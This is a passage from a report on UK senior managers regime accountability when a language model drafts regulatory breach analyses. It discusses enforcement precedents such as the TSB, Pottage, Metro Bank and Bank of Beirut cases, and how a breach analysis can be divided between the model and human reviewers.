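Some firms might let the model close minor incidents without any reviewer. The holder would then have no delegate, and would have kept the authority to decide every case while reading none of them. The firm would find it difficult to present this as effective control unless it had strong evidence that the incidents really were minor.

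If a vendor runs the analysis as a service, the vendor could be a delegate, and the FCA lists failing to review an outside contractor's performance as an example of an SC3 breach. In any case, the wording of SC3 gives a senior manager little protection. The duty of responsibility in section 66A(5) does not mention delegation, so the FCA can rely on it and simply ask what steps the manager took.

### When a wrong analysis is also a personal failing

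A firm can miss a notifiable breach without anyone at the firm committing misconduct. Under the FCA's *COCON 3 General factors for assessing compliance*, a person breaks a conduct rule only if they are personally culpable, whether they are the SMF16 holder or a junior reviewer.

Suppose two lenders use the same model and both miss the second letter template. At Lender A, the SMF16 holder had tested the model on old incidents, connected it to the loan records and had an outside specialist review the results. The operations team had introduced the second template a week earlier without telling anyone. At Lender B, internal audit had warned in March that the drafts relied entirely on the incident log, and the SMF16 holder had put the matter on the agenda for October. The holder at Lender A would have a good answer to a charge of misconduct, but the holder at Lender B knew of the weakness and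 left it in place for months. The FCA's examples of an SC2 breach include unreasonable delay in carrying out recommended improvements after an actual or suspected significant breach.

The FCA's paragraphs on culpability formally apply to conduct-rule cases, not to the duty of responsibility. In a conduct-rule case, a person who took reasonable care over the available information, reached a reasonable conclusion and acted on it is not in breach. Under the duty, care and a reasonable conclusion are two of the 18 considerations the FCA weighs together. The difference is unlikely to matter often, since both tests depend on whether the person behaved reasonably, but an SMF16 holder's one good decision about the model may not outweigh months without monitoring.

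If a regulator does find misconduct, section 66 allows it to do one or more of the following:

- impose a financial penalty of whatever amount it considers appropriate
- suspend the person's approval, for all or part of their function, for up to two years
- attach conditions to the approval for up to two years, such as a requirement to take or avoid a specified action
- limit how long the approval lasts
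- publish a statement of the misconduct

Under section 66, a junior reviewer can face only the penalty and the public statement, because they have no approval to suspend. The FCA has separate powers to ban people it considers unfit and, according to its enforcement manual, to vary a senior manager's approval on its own initiative. Before using section 66, a regulator must issue a warning notice, and the person can refer the final decision to an independent tribunal.

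A senior manager can face proceedings long after a missed breach. The time limit for a regulator to begin proceedings is six years from the first day it knew of the misconduct or had information from which it could reasonably infer it. If the lender never reported the incident, that period may not begin until a customer complains or a supervisor finds the error years later. A manager who has since left the job can still be liable, because the section applies to anyone who was the responsible senior manager at the time.

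### Whether anyone can fairly answer for a system they cannot explain

An SMF16 holder cannot say exactly why a language model wrote "not notifiable", and the engineers who built it often cannot fully explain it either. Many people therefore think it unfair to hold the SMF16 holder accountable. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Treasury Committee heard evidence that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of AI tools, particularly of harm to consumers, because the tools were opaque. The firm adds that it may be unrealistic to examine a supplier's proprietary tool in any detail.

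In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the underlying problem a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does if they can predict and control it. But neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can fully predict its behaviour, because that behaviour depends on what it has learned. Matthias argues that they therefore lack the control that would justify blaming them, and that there may be nobody else to blame.

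The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish was more worried about people being blamed unfairly. In 2019 she wrote about the "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The analyst with three minutes per draft fits this description closely. An SMF16 holder might fit it too, if the board chose the model and then cut the compliance team.

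The usual reply is that the duty requires a manager to control the process but not to understand the model's internals. The FCA accepts that a manager is unlikely to be an expert in every part of a complex business. The manager must understand the business well enough to understand its risks, and should seek an independent opinion if they cannot get an adequate explanation of an issue. An SMF16 holder can find out which records the model receives, who checks its drafts, how often earlier drafts were wrong and who can switch it off. If a supplier will not explain its product, the firm can still test it on past incidents or decline to use it.

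This answers much of Matthias's argument well. The holder must take reasonable steps to stop a bad draft from becoming a missed breach, but does not have to predict each draft. An unpredictable tool is a known risk, and a competent manager would limit what the firm uses it for. The lender's error arose because the second template was missing from the log, and a spreadsheet would have given the same wrong total.

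The reply is weaker when a firm cannot tell how well the process is working. A customer may complain about a wrong balance, but nobody is likely to complain that the lender failed to notify the FCA. Unless someone reopens old decisions, the holder may sincerely believe the model is reliable on very little evidence.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives a difficult example in which a manager introduces a tool for decisions about customers. The tool tested well, but the manager knows it has some unavoidable limitations and puts imperfect safeguards in place. In 95% of cases customers get the same outcome as before, much faster, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable under the current rules.

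An accuracy figure of 95% should reassure a manager much less in breach analysis. Suppose a firm has 400 incidents a year and 20 of them are notifiable. A tool that labelled every incident "not notifiable" would be right 95% of the time and would miss all 20. How the tool performs on notifiable incidents is an obvious question, and an SMF16 holder who accepted the 95% without asking it could not blame the model's complexity.

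Elish's concern is harder to dismiss, because controlling the process requires authority and money. The regulators take some account of this by judging managers in their actual circumstances, and the PRA counts ensuring adequate resources as one of the steps a senior manager might take. An SMF16 holder who cannot get the loan records connected can ask the board to pay for it and, if the board refuses, stop staff from using the model to close incidents. Someone who does neither has a weaker claim to be a scapegoat. The analyst has fewer options and depends on the FCA being realistic, when it applies the culpability test, about what a person can check in three minutes.

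Some of the responsibility gap remains even when the regime works as Parliament intended. If the SMF16 holder and everyone else took reasonable steps and the model still missed the breach, no individual is guilty of misconduct. The lender would still be accountable for failing to notify and could be fined, but its SMF16 holder would keep their job and approval.

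## What past cases say about relying on work done by others

No published decision up to early December 2026 appears to sanction a UK senior manager over an AI system. *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, by the recruitment firm FD Capital, also notes that there is no enforcement precedent, although an FCA executive director told the Treasury Committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm from AI. That may change, as Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported in October 2026 that lawyers expected supervision and enforcement over failings the FCA had detected at more than 200 firms. However, the first fine for breaking the senior manager conduct rules came in 2023, for events that ended in 2018. At that pace, a breach missed in 2026 would lead to a decision in about 2031.

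Until then, the closest guidance comes from older cases in which managers relied on a supplier, a team of specialists or a lawyer. Addleshaw Goddard reads these cases as requiring senior managers to consider what a new tool is for, what it depends on, how the firm tested and approved it, and how well it performs in use. Addleshaw Goddard doubts that this approach is sufficient for tools that replace a human decision. It is better suited to a breach-analysis model whose drafts a person still approves.

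### The supplier's letter at TSB

Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers off computer systems it rented from Lloyds, its former owner, and onto a new platform. SABIS, the IT arm of TSB's Spanish parent company, had built the platform. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile, telephone and branch services failed. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully.

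Abarca was responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, which depended on 85 other suppliers. TSB had no direct contracts with those suppliers for this work. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), SABIS wrote to Abarca about two weeks before the move, reporting some test results and saying it felt "comfortable" that the remaining tests would reveal no cause for concern. It added that three of the four most critical suppliers had confirmed they were ready and that it expected the fourth to do the same. SABIS had asked the suppliers only the day before, and most of the assurances came with a list of unfinished tasks or tests.

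Abarca knew that some tests were outstanding, but he did not ask SABIS for an updated letter once they were complete. He did not seek further formal assurance from the suppliers or check whether SABIS had examined the suppliers' answers critically. He also did not have TSB formally reassess SABIS after problems with services that had already moved, such as the mobile app and cash machines. The day before the board considered the move, he signed an attestation whose only paragraph on SABIS ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers included a 972-page memorandum but not the letter.

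The PRA concluded that Abarca had relied too heavily on a letter that was partly a statement of good intentions. It found that he had breached its Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which matches the FCA's SC2, by not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB complied with the outsourcing rules. The PRA fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 (15% of his annual income of about £777,000) because he settled. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. The law firm Linklaters described this as the first enforcement action for breach of the senior manager conduct rules. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning.

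An SMF16 holder could easily receive a similar letter. The vendor of the lender's model might write that the model "performed well in testing" and that the connection to the second letter template will be ready by launch. The holder would need to ask which incidents the vendor tested, how many of them were notifiable, and what was still unfinished. After launch, someone would have to check that the connection worked. A good contract would not be enough, because the PRA did not let Abarca rely on the other suppliers having contracts that followed its rules.

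The holder would need to apply the same caution to the statement "all relevant records were reviewed" in a draft, and check it against the system's log.

TSB's migration was far larger than buying a compliance tool, and the bank could not practically reverse it, so much depended on the assurance it obtained before the migration weekend. A lender can run an AI model alongside its analysts for three months and stop using it at any point. The SMF16 holder therefore needs less certainty on the first day, but has less excuse for failing to reassess the model after early mistakes.

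### Pottage and the warning signs

John Pottage became chief executive of UBS's UK wealth management business in September 2006. Over the next ten months, several compliance problems emerged, including alleged payment fraud, unauthorised trading and breaches of the rules on client money. He had each one investigated and, in July 2007, ordered a comprehensive review of the firm's controls. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, thought he should have ordered it much sooner and decided to fine him £100,000. In April 2012, the Upper Tribunal, which rehears such cases from the beginning, found no misconduct.

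The case predates the regime, but the rule at issue was very similar to SC2, on compliance with regulatory requirements.

The FSA proved that the business had serious flaws, but not that Pottage had behaved unreasonably. According to a law report, the Law Gazette's *Financial services*, the flaws affected the operational risk framework, management information and compliance monitoring. The Tribunal found that Pottage had seen too little evidence at the time to show that he needed to "dig deeper" in challenging his team. A law firm's summary on JD Supra adds that he was active on risk and management committees, and that the Tribunal thought he had reasonably accepted the assurances he received. Nobody in UBS's risk or compliance teams had suggested a wider review. Comsure's *Senior management responsibility* points out that the FSA had not spotted the need for one either.

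The FSA and the Tribunal disagreed mainly about what the warning signs meant. The FSA regarded each problem as a sign that the whole system of controls might be faulty. The Tribunal thought it reasonable to deal with the problems as they arose, and within the bounds of reasonableness to wait until July 2007 before starting a general overhaul. The FSA accepted the ruling, but City AM's *FSA loses case against senior UBS banker* reported that the loss had not deterred it from pursuing senior managers.

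The Upper Tribunal judged Pottage on what he could see at the time. In *Roberts v FCA* (2015), it warned against "attributing greater significance" to matters "in the light of subsequent events". It repeated the warning in *Donaldson and Arden v FCA* (2025), but also cited judgments that treat documents from the time as generally more reliable than a witness's later memory. A manager who wants protection from hindsight therefore needs emails or minutes from the time.

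An SMF16 holder could use Pottage's defence if competent people had tested the model, reported good results and given no hint of trouble. The defence would probably be weaker than it was for Pottage, because he was a general manager who relied on specialists in risk and compliance, and the SMF16 holder is such a specialist, at least on whether an incident is notifiable. Comsure's *Upper Tribunal unanimously clears John Pottage of misconduct* reports the Tribunal's remark that a risk expert's perception of the flaws might have been "better focussed" earlier.

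A lack of warnings is also less reassuring when a model and a hurried reviewer do the checking. Pottage's specialists had a duty to look for problems and the means to find them. If the lender's model receives only the incident log and the analyst has three minutes per draft, neither is likely to find the second template, so the holder can infer very little from months without a warning.

The SMF16 holder also cannot safely assume that correcting errors one by one is enough. Suppose a reviewer corrects three drafts in a month, all of which failed to consider customers in arrears. The cause is probably a fault in the instructions or the data, which would also affect drafts that nobody corrected. A competent SMF16 holder would look for that fault and reopen some of the other decisions.

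### The half-hour meeting at Metro Bank

*Donaldson and Arden v FCA* is the most useful recent decision on how far an executive can rely on someone else's work. The issue was whether Metro Bank's chief executive, Craig Donaldson, and its finance chief, David Arden, were "knowingly concerned" in the bank's breach of the Listing Rules, which govern what listed companies tell investors. The case was not brought under the regime.

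In October 2018, Metro Bank reported risk-weighted assets, a measure of lending that determines how much capital a bank needs, of £7,398 million. Both men knew that the bank had applied a 50% weighting to some commercial property loans when the rules required 100%. The bank itself estimated that the correct figure was almost £600 million higher. When it published amended numbers in January 2019, its shares fell 39%.

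The defence argued in part that the bank had relied on its outside lawyers. Arden and a colleague had spoken to a partner for about half an hour after a training session. They gave the lawyers no papers and never asked them to confirm the advice in writing. Arden wrongly told the partner that the estimate came from sampling and that the PRA had agreed that the bank did not need to change its regulatory reporting immediately. He did not mention the forthcoming trading update, and the partner advised on a different question, whether the bank had to make an immediate announcement.

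The Upper Tribunal held that the bank could not reasonably treat this as advice on the update and that, even if the bank had wanted such advice, it had not instructed the lawyers with reasonable care. The Tribunal upheld the findings against both men but cut their penalties by a quarter, to £167,325 for Donaldson and £100,950 for Arden.

A model's answer is similarly limited by its instructions and records. If compliance staff ask whether 6,200 late statements are notifiable but don't mention that the balances were wrong, even a sound answer about lateness gives the SMF16 holder no basis for a decision about the balances. The defence argued that lawyers should identify the whole legal framework, but the Tribunal still found the bank's reliance unreasonable. A manager would find it even harder to argue that a model should have flagged a letter template nobody had mentioned. The firm can instruct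 the model to list missing facts, but the list may not include the template.

The Tribunal also rejected the argument that the error did not count until consultants had finished measuring it. A bank that knows of an error, and knows it might be material, cannot assume it is immaterial. The Listing Rules concern published information, not reports to a regulator, so the decision does not settle how the FCA's notification rules apply. Still, an SMF16 holder who knows the list of 310 may be incomplete should be very wary of a draft written as if it were complete.

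### What a compliance officer told the regulator

Anthony Wills became compliance officer of Bank of Beirut's UK subsidiary in July 2011. The bank had fewer than 1,000 customers, mostly from countries with a high risk of financial crime. The regulator had told the bank to develop and run an adequate compliance monitoring plan by September 2011. Wills did only limited monitoring under the first version of the plan, and did not start work under the replacement plan until a year after the deadline.

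According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2015), Wills agreed in an internal email on 25 June 2012 that the plan was not yet fully in place. The next day he told the regulator that the required actions "have been implemented". In August, he said by phone that the new plan had begun, which was also untrue. He then told senior management that he had been "fairly guarded" on the call. The FCA fined him £19,600, after a settlement discount, for failing to be open and cooperative.

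Wills knew the facts, unlike a manager misled by a bad draft. But he was not the only author of the bank's letters and reports. In July 2012, he had the chance to comment on a report that gave the impression that monitoring had started or was about to start, but he submitted it with that passage unchanged. The next day he commented on a draft of another report and again left the section on monitoring unchanged. The FCA held him responsible because he was best placed to know that monitoring had not begun.

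An SMF16 holder who approves a notification drafted by a model could make the same mistake. If the firm's action plan says staff "will introduce" weekly checks, a model might well write that the firm "has introduced" them. A holder who knows the checks have not started has to correct the sentence before it goes to the FCA.

Wills also said that he had too few resources and felt pressure from senior management to be "careful" with the regulator. The FCA accepted that management had influenced him but did not treat this as an excuse. A shortage of reviewers may therefore help an SMF16 holder explain why checks on the model were incomplete, but it would not excuse telling the FCA that they were complete. In Wills's case, the FCA also fined the bank and, according to an FCA statement, its internal auditor, Michael Allin, whose penalty would have been £14,100 without a settlement discount.

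### Invented citations in the High Court

English courts have already dealt with professionals who submitted false material that AI had generated or probably generated. In June 2025, the High Court gave a joint judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In *Ayinde*, a housing claim, a barrister had submitted a document citing five judgments that did not exist. She denied using AI to write it, but the court thought that she had either done so or deliberately included false citations.

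In *Al-Haroun*, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their professional regulators but did not begin contempt proceedings. It held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they used the AI themselves or relied on someone else who did. The judges compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility when relying on a trainee's work.

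The solicitor was in a similar position to an SMF16 holder who accepts a colleague's approval without asking what the colleague checked. If the lender's draft cites a rule in the FCA Handbook, somebody should look up the rule and read it. This takes a minute or two, so there is little excuse for skipping it.

However, a citation is unusually easy to check, because a reviewer can look the case up in the law reports. No database lists the wrong balances that the lender has yet to discover. A reviewer could verify every rule in the draft and still approve the wrong answer because the second template was missing from the log.

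The duties differ too. A lawyer is responsible to the court for the particular document, and one false citation can be enough for a referral. The SMF16 holder must take reasonable steps to control a process that may produce hundreds of drafts, and the FCA does not expect the holder to read each one. *Ayinde* therefore applies more directly to the junior reviewer. The part most relevant to the holder is an aside in which the judges told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make sure lawyers met their duties when using AI.

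### How rarely the regime has led to fines

Regulators have brought very few cases of this kind. The PRA fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808, partly for failing to take reasonable steps to control the business. According to JD Supra, this was the third successful action by either regulator against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules since March 2016, and the second about reasonable steps. The law firm Macfarlanes quotes the PRA as saying the standard for a chief executive was "more exacting" than for the bank's other senior managers.

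CMS's *FCA* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the FCA also fined Kristo Käärmann, chief executive of the payments company Wise, £350,000 under SC4. The UK tax authority had penalised him for deliberately failing to notify it of a tax liability. He knew about the tax issues for more than seven months but did not properly consider their significance or tell the FCA. He had not relied on anyone else's work, but an SMF16 holder who knows about a serious incident and leaves the draft analysis in a queue could face a similar complaint.

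Critics see the low numbers as a failure because Parliament created the regime in response to how few bankers had faced personal consequences after the financial crisis. Defenders reply that the purpose was to change how managers behave, which a count of fines does not measure. In *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, Hickman and Brener (2025) interviewed people who had implemented the regime or were personally subject to it. The interviewees agreed that documentation and accountability had improved, but had mixed views on culture. They thought the lack of enforcement mattered little, except for the signal it sends.

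These interviews only partly support the defenders. The interviewees could be fined themselves, so they have an obvious reason not to mind a shortage of fines. They also thought that firms had worked hardest on the regime at its launch and that regulators had since turned their attention elsewhere. The exception for signalling is quite important for AI, because a published case would give managers a much better idea of how much checking is enough.

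The small total is also less comforting for heads of compliance than for other executives. Comsure notes that before the Pottage case, the FSA tended to act against people directly involved in a failure, managers of small firms, and those with clear responsibility for an area, such as compliance officers. The director of the twelve-person lender, who holds SMF16 and approves the model's drafts, fits all three. Comsure adds that the regulator was generally cautious about pursuing gatekeepers unless their failings were clear. That caution would help an SMF16 holder who had tested the model but missed an obscure fault, but probably not one who had ignored an auditor's warning about the model.

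## Dividing a breach analysis between the model and a person

An SMF16 holder who relies on a model needs to know which parts of a breach analysis it does well. The analysis has seven tasks: gathering the facts, finding the rule, deciding whether the firm broke it, judging how significant the breach was, deciding whether to notify a regulator, finding the cause and setting redress. A model can help with each task, but it tends to make different kinds of mistakes in each. A reviewer who gives every part of the draft the same attention will probably spend too long on the easy parts and too little time on the rest.

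### Gathering the facts

A language model can turn an incident log, a thousand complaint letters and a year of software change records into a timeline in a few minutes. If the firm connects it to the loan system, it can also write a query that compares the balance on every statement with the balance on the account. Few analysts would have time to do either by hand.

The main danger is that a draft can omit important information without the reader noticing. A draft based on the lender's incident log gives a figure of 310 wrong balances but does not show that the count covered only one of the two letter templates. A model may also fill a gap with a guess, for example by giving the date of the first complaint as the date the fault began. Mills warns that a firm may also be unable to show how a model reached its result.

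The reviewer therefore has to find out who counted the 310 and how, and then look at something outside the records the model received. This second check can be quick. If 3,000 of the 6,200 late statements were wrong, almost half of the 5,890 not on the list would contain an error, and opening five of those 5,890 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Such a small check could easily miss a much rarer error, so finding none in five accounts would not show that the list is complete.

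### Finding the rule

A model is well suited to searching a long rulebook, provided that it has the right version. The FCA's numerical guidance on when to report problems took effect on 1 June 2026, so a model that relies on older text will not apply it. The FCA also announced new rules on incidents and third parties in March 2026 (*Weekly news and publications alerts*, 2026), and a further version of its *SUP 15.3 General notification requirements* is due on 18 March 2027. Compliance should give the model a dated copy of the rules and name someone to replace that copy when the rules change.

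Finding the correct legal source matters because the source determines whether a firm must report minor breaches. Under SUP 15.3, a firm must notify the FCA of a breach of an FCA rule, or of the Consumer Credit Act, only if the breach is significant. But it must report even a minor breach of many other requirements, including those in the Financial Services and Markets Act itself and in much of the law on markets and bank capital that the UK kept from the EU. If the model is instructed to assess significance without first identifying the source, it may dismiss a minor breach that the firm had to report.

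The Consumer Credit Act 1974 requires the lender to send a yearly statement, and a lender that sends one too late can lose its right to interest for the period of delay. A draft that cites only the FCA's rules on clear communication could leave out money owed to thousands of customers whose balances were correct. Someone who knows consumer credit law would probably notice the omission at once, but a generalist reading a confidently worded draft might not.

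### Deciding whether the firm broke it

Some rules contain a date or a number, which a model can compare with the facts fairly reliably. Others set a standard, such as the Consumer Duty's requirement that firms act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA's *Good and Poor Practice on identifying and rectifying harm* (2026) measures remedial action under the Duty against what one could reasonably expect of a prudent firm with the same product. Deciding whether the lender should have tested its letters after the software change also requires applying a standard.

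A model can give a reasonable answer to the question, but perhaps a different one each time. Mills points out that models may respond differently to similar questions when the wording or context varies, which is hard to justify where a firm needs to be consistent. The wording of the incident log may also change the answer. If the operations team called the wrong balances a "formatting issue", the draft may well treat them as one.

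A person has to make this judgement and should have access to the firm's earlier decisions. It may help to have the model write two short arguments, one that the firm broke the rule and one that it did not, with no recommendation. The reviewer then has to choose between them, which is harder to do without thinking than clicking "approve".

### Judging significance

The FCA tells firms to judge the significance of a rule breach by four factors, none of which has a numerical threshold: potential financial losses to customers or the firm, how often the breach occurred, what it implies about the firm's systems and controls, and whether the firm was slow to identify or correct it.

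Principle 11 is broader. It requires a firm to disclose anything about itself of which the FCA would reasonably expect notice, whether or not the firm has broken a rule. Since June 2026, the FCA has given some numerical examples of what it expects to hear about. They include circumstances that the firm considers:

- may adversely affect at least 40% of the customers of a product or service
- may lead to redress of £10 million or more, or of at least half the firm's last annual revenue from that product
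- may lead to redress that would damage the firm's capital adequacy or solvency
- have led, or may lead, to a comparatively high number of complaints, which in the firm's opinion point to a recurring or systemic problem
- may cost two or more consumers over £10,000 each

A model can easily do this arithmetic for the lender. The late statements went to 6,200 of 40,000 customers, or 15.5%. Redress of £10 million would require paying over £3,300 to each of 3,000 customers, which is implausible for a temporary error in a balance. The lender therefore seems to fall below the main numerical thresholds even if the true number of wrong balances is 3,000, and a draft might classify the incident as not notifiable.

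That conclusion would be a mistake, because the thresholds illustrate Principle 11 and do not replace the four factors that apply to a breach of a rule. On those factors, 3,000 wrong balances, an unnoticed second template and a defective count look much more serious than 310 errors that the firm found promptly. The thresholds are not a safe harbour under Principle 11 either. In the consultation, many smaller firms worried that such high figures would lead to underreporting. The FCA's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026) responds that firms should use their judgement and report issues that may indicate a recurring or systemic problem, even below a threshold.

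The reviewer also needs to add what the firm knows about its history. For example, the lender may have had a similar fault last year, or its chief executive may have promised the FCA in the spring that statements would improve. Either fact could change the answer but is unlikely to be in an incident log.

### Deciding whether to notify

The SMF16 holder or a named deputy should decide whether to notify, because the two possible errors have such different consequences. An unnecessary notification takes some of the firm's time and perhaps leads to an awkward conversation. If the firm wrongly decides not to notify, it will usually close the incident, and possibly nobody will look at it again.

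More than one rule can require a report. Besides Principle 11 and the rule on significant breaches, the FCA requires firms to report matters with a serious regulatory impact, such as those that could significantly harm the firm's reputation. Firms must also report significant irregularities in their accounting or other records, even without evidence of fraud, which might include the lender's wrong balances. A model can usefully check an incident against each rule, because a busy analyst may stop at the first one that does not apply.

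A bank or insurer also has to consider the PRA, whose Fundamental Rule 7 is the counterpart to the FCA's Principle 11. The PRA's notification rules in force in 2014 used the same words on timing as the FCA's. Where both regulators required a report, the PRA expected the firm to comply with both sets of rules, so a firm should not assume that telling one regulator is enough.

The firm must notify the FCA "immediately", and the duty covers a breach that may have occurred as well as one that has, so a firm cannot wait until its analysis is complete. In the same consultation, consumer groups and public bodies suggested a fixed period, such as five business days after a firm identifies an issue, but the FCA kept "immediately". For an urgent matter, the FCA expects the firm to phone its usual supervisor before sending the written notification, and says that a voicemail is unlikely to be enough.

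The written notification should describe the circumstances, identify the rule, and say what the firm has done or will do about the breach. A model can draft this in a minute, but may make it sound more certain than the facts allow. Under SUP 15.6, the firm must take reasonable steps to ensure that what it tells the FCA is complete and factually accurate. Any estimate must be "fairly and properly based after appropriate enquiries". If the firm cannot obtain some information, it should say so. For example, the lender should write "we have found 310 so far and have not yet checked the second template" rather than "310 customers received a wrong balance".

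If the lender later discovers that the figure is 3,000, or has information that reasonably suggests it is, it must tell the FCA immediately, explain why the first figure was wrong and supply the right one as soon as it can. Section 398 of the Financial Services and Markets Act makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give a regulator materially false or misleading information, and an officer of the firm can be liable too. An honest error in a draft is neither knowing nor reckless, but a manager who knew that the model often misstated figures and sent its text unchecked could look reckless.

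The FCA is also entitled to treat any notification it receives as one the firm authorised. It suggests that firms consider procedures to ensure that only appropriate employees send notifications. The simplest such procedure for an AI agent is to give it no access to the system the firm uses to submit them.

Under SC4, disclosure is also a personal duty of the SMF16 holder. Sending the draft through the legal department does not suspend that duty. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) added guidance that SC4 does not require anyone to hand over legally privileged communications, but the duty to report the underlying matter applies even if lawyers are advising on it.

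### Flagged on Monday, read on Friday

Suppose the model processes an incident on Monday morning and labels it a probable serious breach. The alert goes to a shared queue. The analyst who normally reads the queue is on leave, so a colleague opens it on Friday afternoon and calls the FCA within the hour. The firm may have been four days late, depending on whether it "knew" of the breach when the model labelled it or when the colleague read the alert.

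Under SUP 15.3, the duty begins when the firm "becomes aware, or has information which reasonably suggests" that a notifiable breach may have occurred. "Becomes aware" points to Friday, because a company becomes aware of things through people and no person had read the alert before then. But a firm can have information that none of its staff has read, such as an unopened auditor's letter, so "has information" points to Monday. The duty may have begun even earlier if the incident log already contained the facts.

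A large bank holds billions of records, and some combination of them will always reveal an error that nobody has found. Merely holding these records can't be enough, because the firm would then be late from the moment the error occurred, and the words "reasonably suggests" would mean very little. A flag is different from raw data because the model has already singled out the incident. A firm could still argue that one flag suggests little if nine in ten are false alarms. But that argument is awkward for a firm that installed the tool to find breaches, and the rule covers breaches that only "may have" occurred.

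An older case supports this. In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), two employees of an investment company bought a large shareholding without telling the board, and the company did not give the legally required notice. The Privy Council, on an appeal from New Zealand, treated the employees' knowledge as the company's. Otherwise, it reasoned, a company would benefit from monitoring its investment managers as little as possible. Similarly, a firm should not benefit from leaving a queue unread. But *Meridian* concerned what people knew, and nobody at this firm knew about the flag before Friday.

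Monday is therefore the safer assumption. The rules clearly require the firm to notify on suspicion and allow no grace period for an unread alert. They leave open whether a model's unread output is information the firm "has", how reliable a flag must be before it reasonably suggests a breach, and how long a firm may check a flag before its notification is no longer immediate.

The position of individuals is easier to assess. The colleague who opened the queue on Friday acted properly, because the standard in the SC2 guidance on passing on reportable matters is prompt disclosure. The FCA had proposed "without delay" but removed it after firms objected. The SMF16 holder has to explain why a serious alert could reach only one person, who was away.

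If the model flags a possible breach on Monday and nobody reads the alert until Friday, Friday's notification to the FCA should mention Monday's flag. "We became aware on Friday" may be true of the staff, but it omits the earlier flag, which the FCA would want to know about. The wait may also make the breach more significant, because delay in identifying a breach is one of the four factors in significance. An incident that was borderline on Monday may be clearly notifiable by Friday, partly because of the delay. A firm can avoid most of this delay by sending serious flags to two named people and having the system telephone a third if neither opens the message within a few hours.

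### Finding the cause and setting redress

The lender should not wait for these last two tasks before notifying, although its findings may change what it has to report. The FCA expects a firm to ask what the root cause was, how long the problem has lasted, how many other customers it may have affected and whether any of them are in vulnerable circumstances.

Models are good at grouping complaints and comparing them with other events. In one of the FCA's examples of good practice, a firm noticed a surge in complaints on a single day and linked it to a system change that had locked customers out of their accounts. A model could find such a match in minutes, but it could also find a false one, because large firms change their systems so often that some change will precede almost any incident.

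Even a correct match may not fully explain a breach. A software change caused the lender's wrong balances, but that does not explain why nobody tested the letters afterwards. A person has to question the engineers, reproduce the error if possible and check next month's statements to see whether the correction worked. TLT's *FCA updates complaints and root cause analysis good practice guidance*, a law firm's summary of FCA findings, reports that most firms in the sample had a framework for finding root causes, but many did not record the effect of their changes.

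When the firm sets redress, the model can write the calculation, but ordinary software should run it, because language models still occasionally make mistakes when they generate long lists of figures. Losses that do not appear in the loan records are harder to assess. For example, a customer might overpay by £200 because of a wrong balance, miss a rent payment as a result and incur a fee from the landlord. A model with access only to the loan system would propose refunding the £200 but not the fee.

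The FCA says that best practice is to pay redress in all cases where it is due, and that minimum amounts should be exceptional. A model might propose leaving out very small refunds, which would be sensible in many commercial settings. Someone with authority has to decide whom the exercise covers, how the firm calculates the payments and what it tells customers. In a large firm, a compliance board might make these decisions. The FCA also describes smaller firms where the chief compliance officer oversaw redress, and much smaller ones that asked a "critical friend", sometimes an outside consultant, to challenge their assumptions.

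The decision on redress can also affect the decision on notification. The FCA says Principle 11 likely requires a firm to notify it when the firm decides to offer redress proactively after finding a systemic or recurring issue or failing to prevent foreseeable harm. A draft that recommends refunds for 310 customers but labels the incident "not notifiable" may therefore be inconsistent, and a reviewer could catch this in three minutes without opening any customer accounts.

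### Reports about individual conduct

Once a firm knows the cause, it may discipline someone, which can require a separate report. Under section 64C of the Financial Services and Markets Act, the firm must tell the regulator if it gives a member of staff a formal written warning, suspends or dismisses them, or reduces or recovers their pay for behaviour that broke a conduct rule. Under guidance the FCA added in April 2026, suspending someone only while the firm investigates does not count.

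For most staff, the firm sends these reports once a year. If the lender gives the junior analyst a formal warning for approving a draft despite complaints from customers outside the list of 310, the warning goes into the annual report. If the analyst's breach was also significant, the lender must notify the FCA immediately and still include the breach in the annual report, because the two reports contain different details. A firm may have to notify the FCA of a suspected serious breach before it finishes investigating.

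The 2026 changes altered when firms must notify the FCA about some senior people who are not approved as senior managers, including board directors without a senior management function and anyone temporarily standing in for a senior manager. If a deputy covers for the SMF16 holder for ten weeks, ignores an auditor's warning about the model, and receives a formal warning for breaking SC2, the firm must now notify the FCA immediately instead of waiting for the annual report. Reports about approved senior managers follow a different procedure, with their own forms.

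A model should have little part in deciding whether a colleague was at fault, because an incident log records who clicked "approve" but not what that person could see or how many drafts were waiting. The model is more useful for reminding compliance staff to check for later disciplinary action. Such action often comes months after compliance has closed the incident, and it is recorded in personnel files that the breach-analysis system rightly cannot access. Someone in compliance therefore has to compare the two sets of records before the annual report is due.

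### Where this work falls on the autonomy spectrum

The autonomy spectrum in the Mills Review can be used to describe how much of a breach analysis a firm has left to the model. The Review charts where several sets of rules come under strain as the person's role shrinks. The table applies the spectrum's five levels to breach analysis and gives the Review's finding on the senior managers regime at each level.

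| Level and human role | In a breach analysis | Mills on the regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | An analyst has the model summarise the incident log | Operates effectively |
| 2. Collaborator | The analyst and the model build the timeline together, and the analyst corrects it | Operates effectively |
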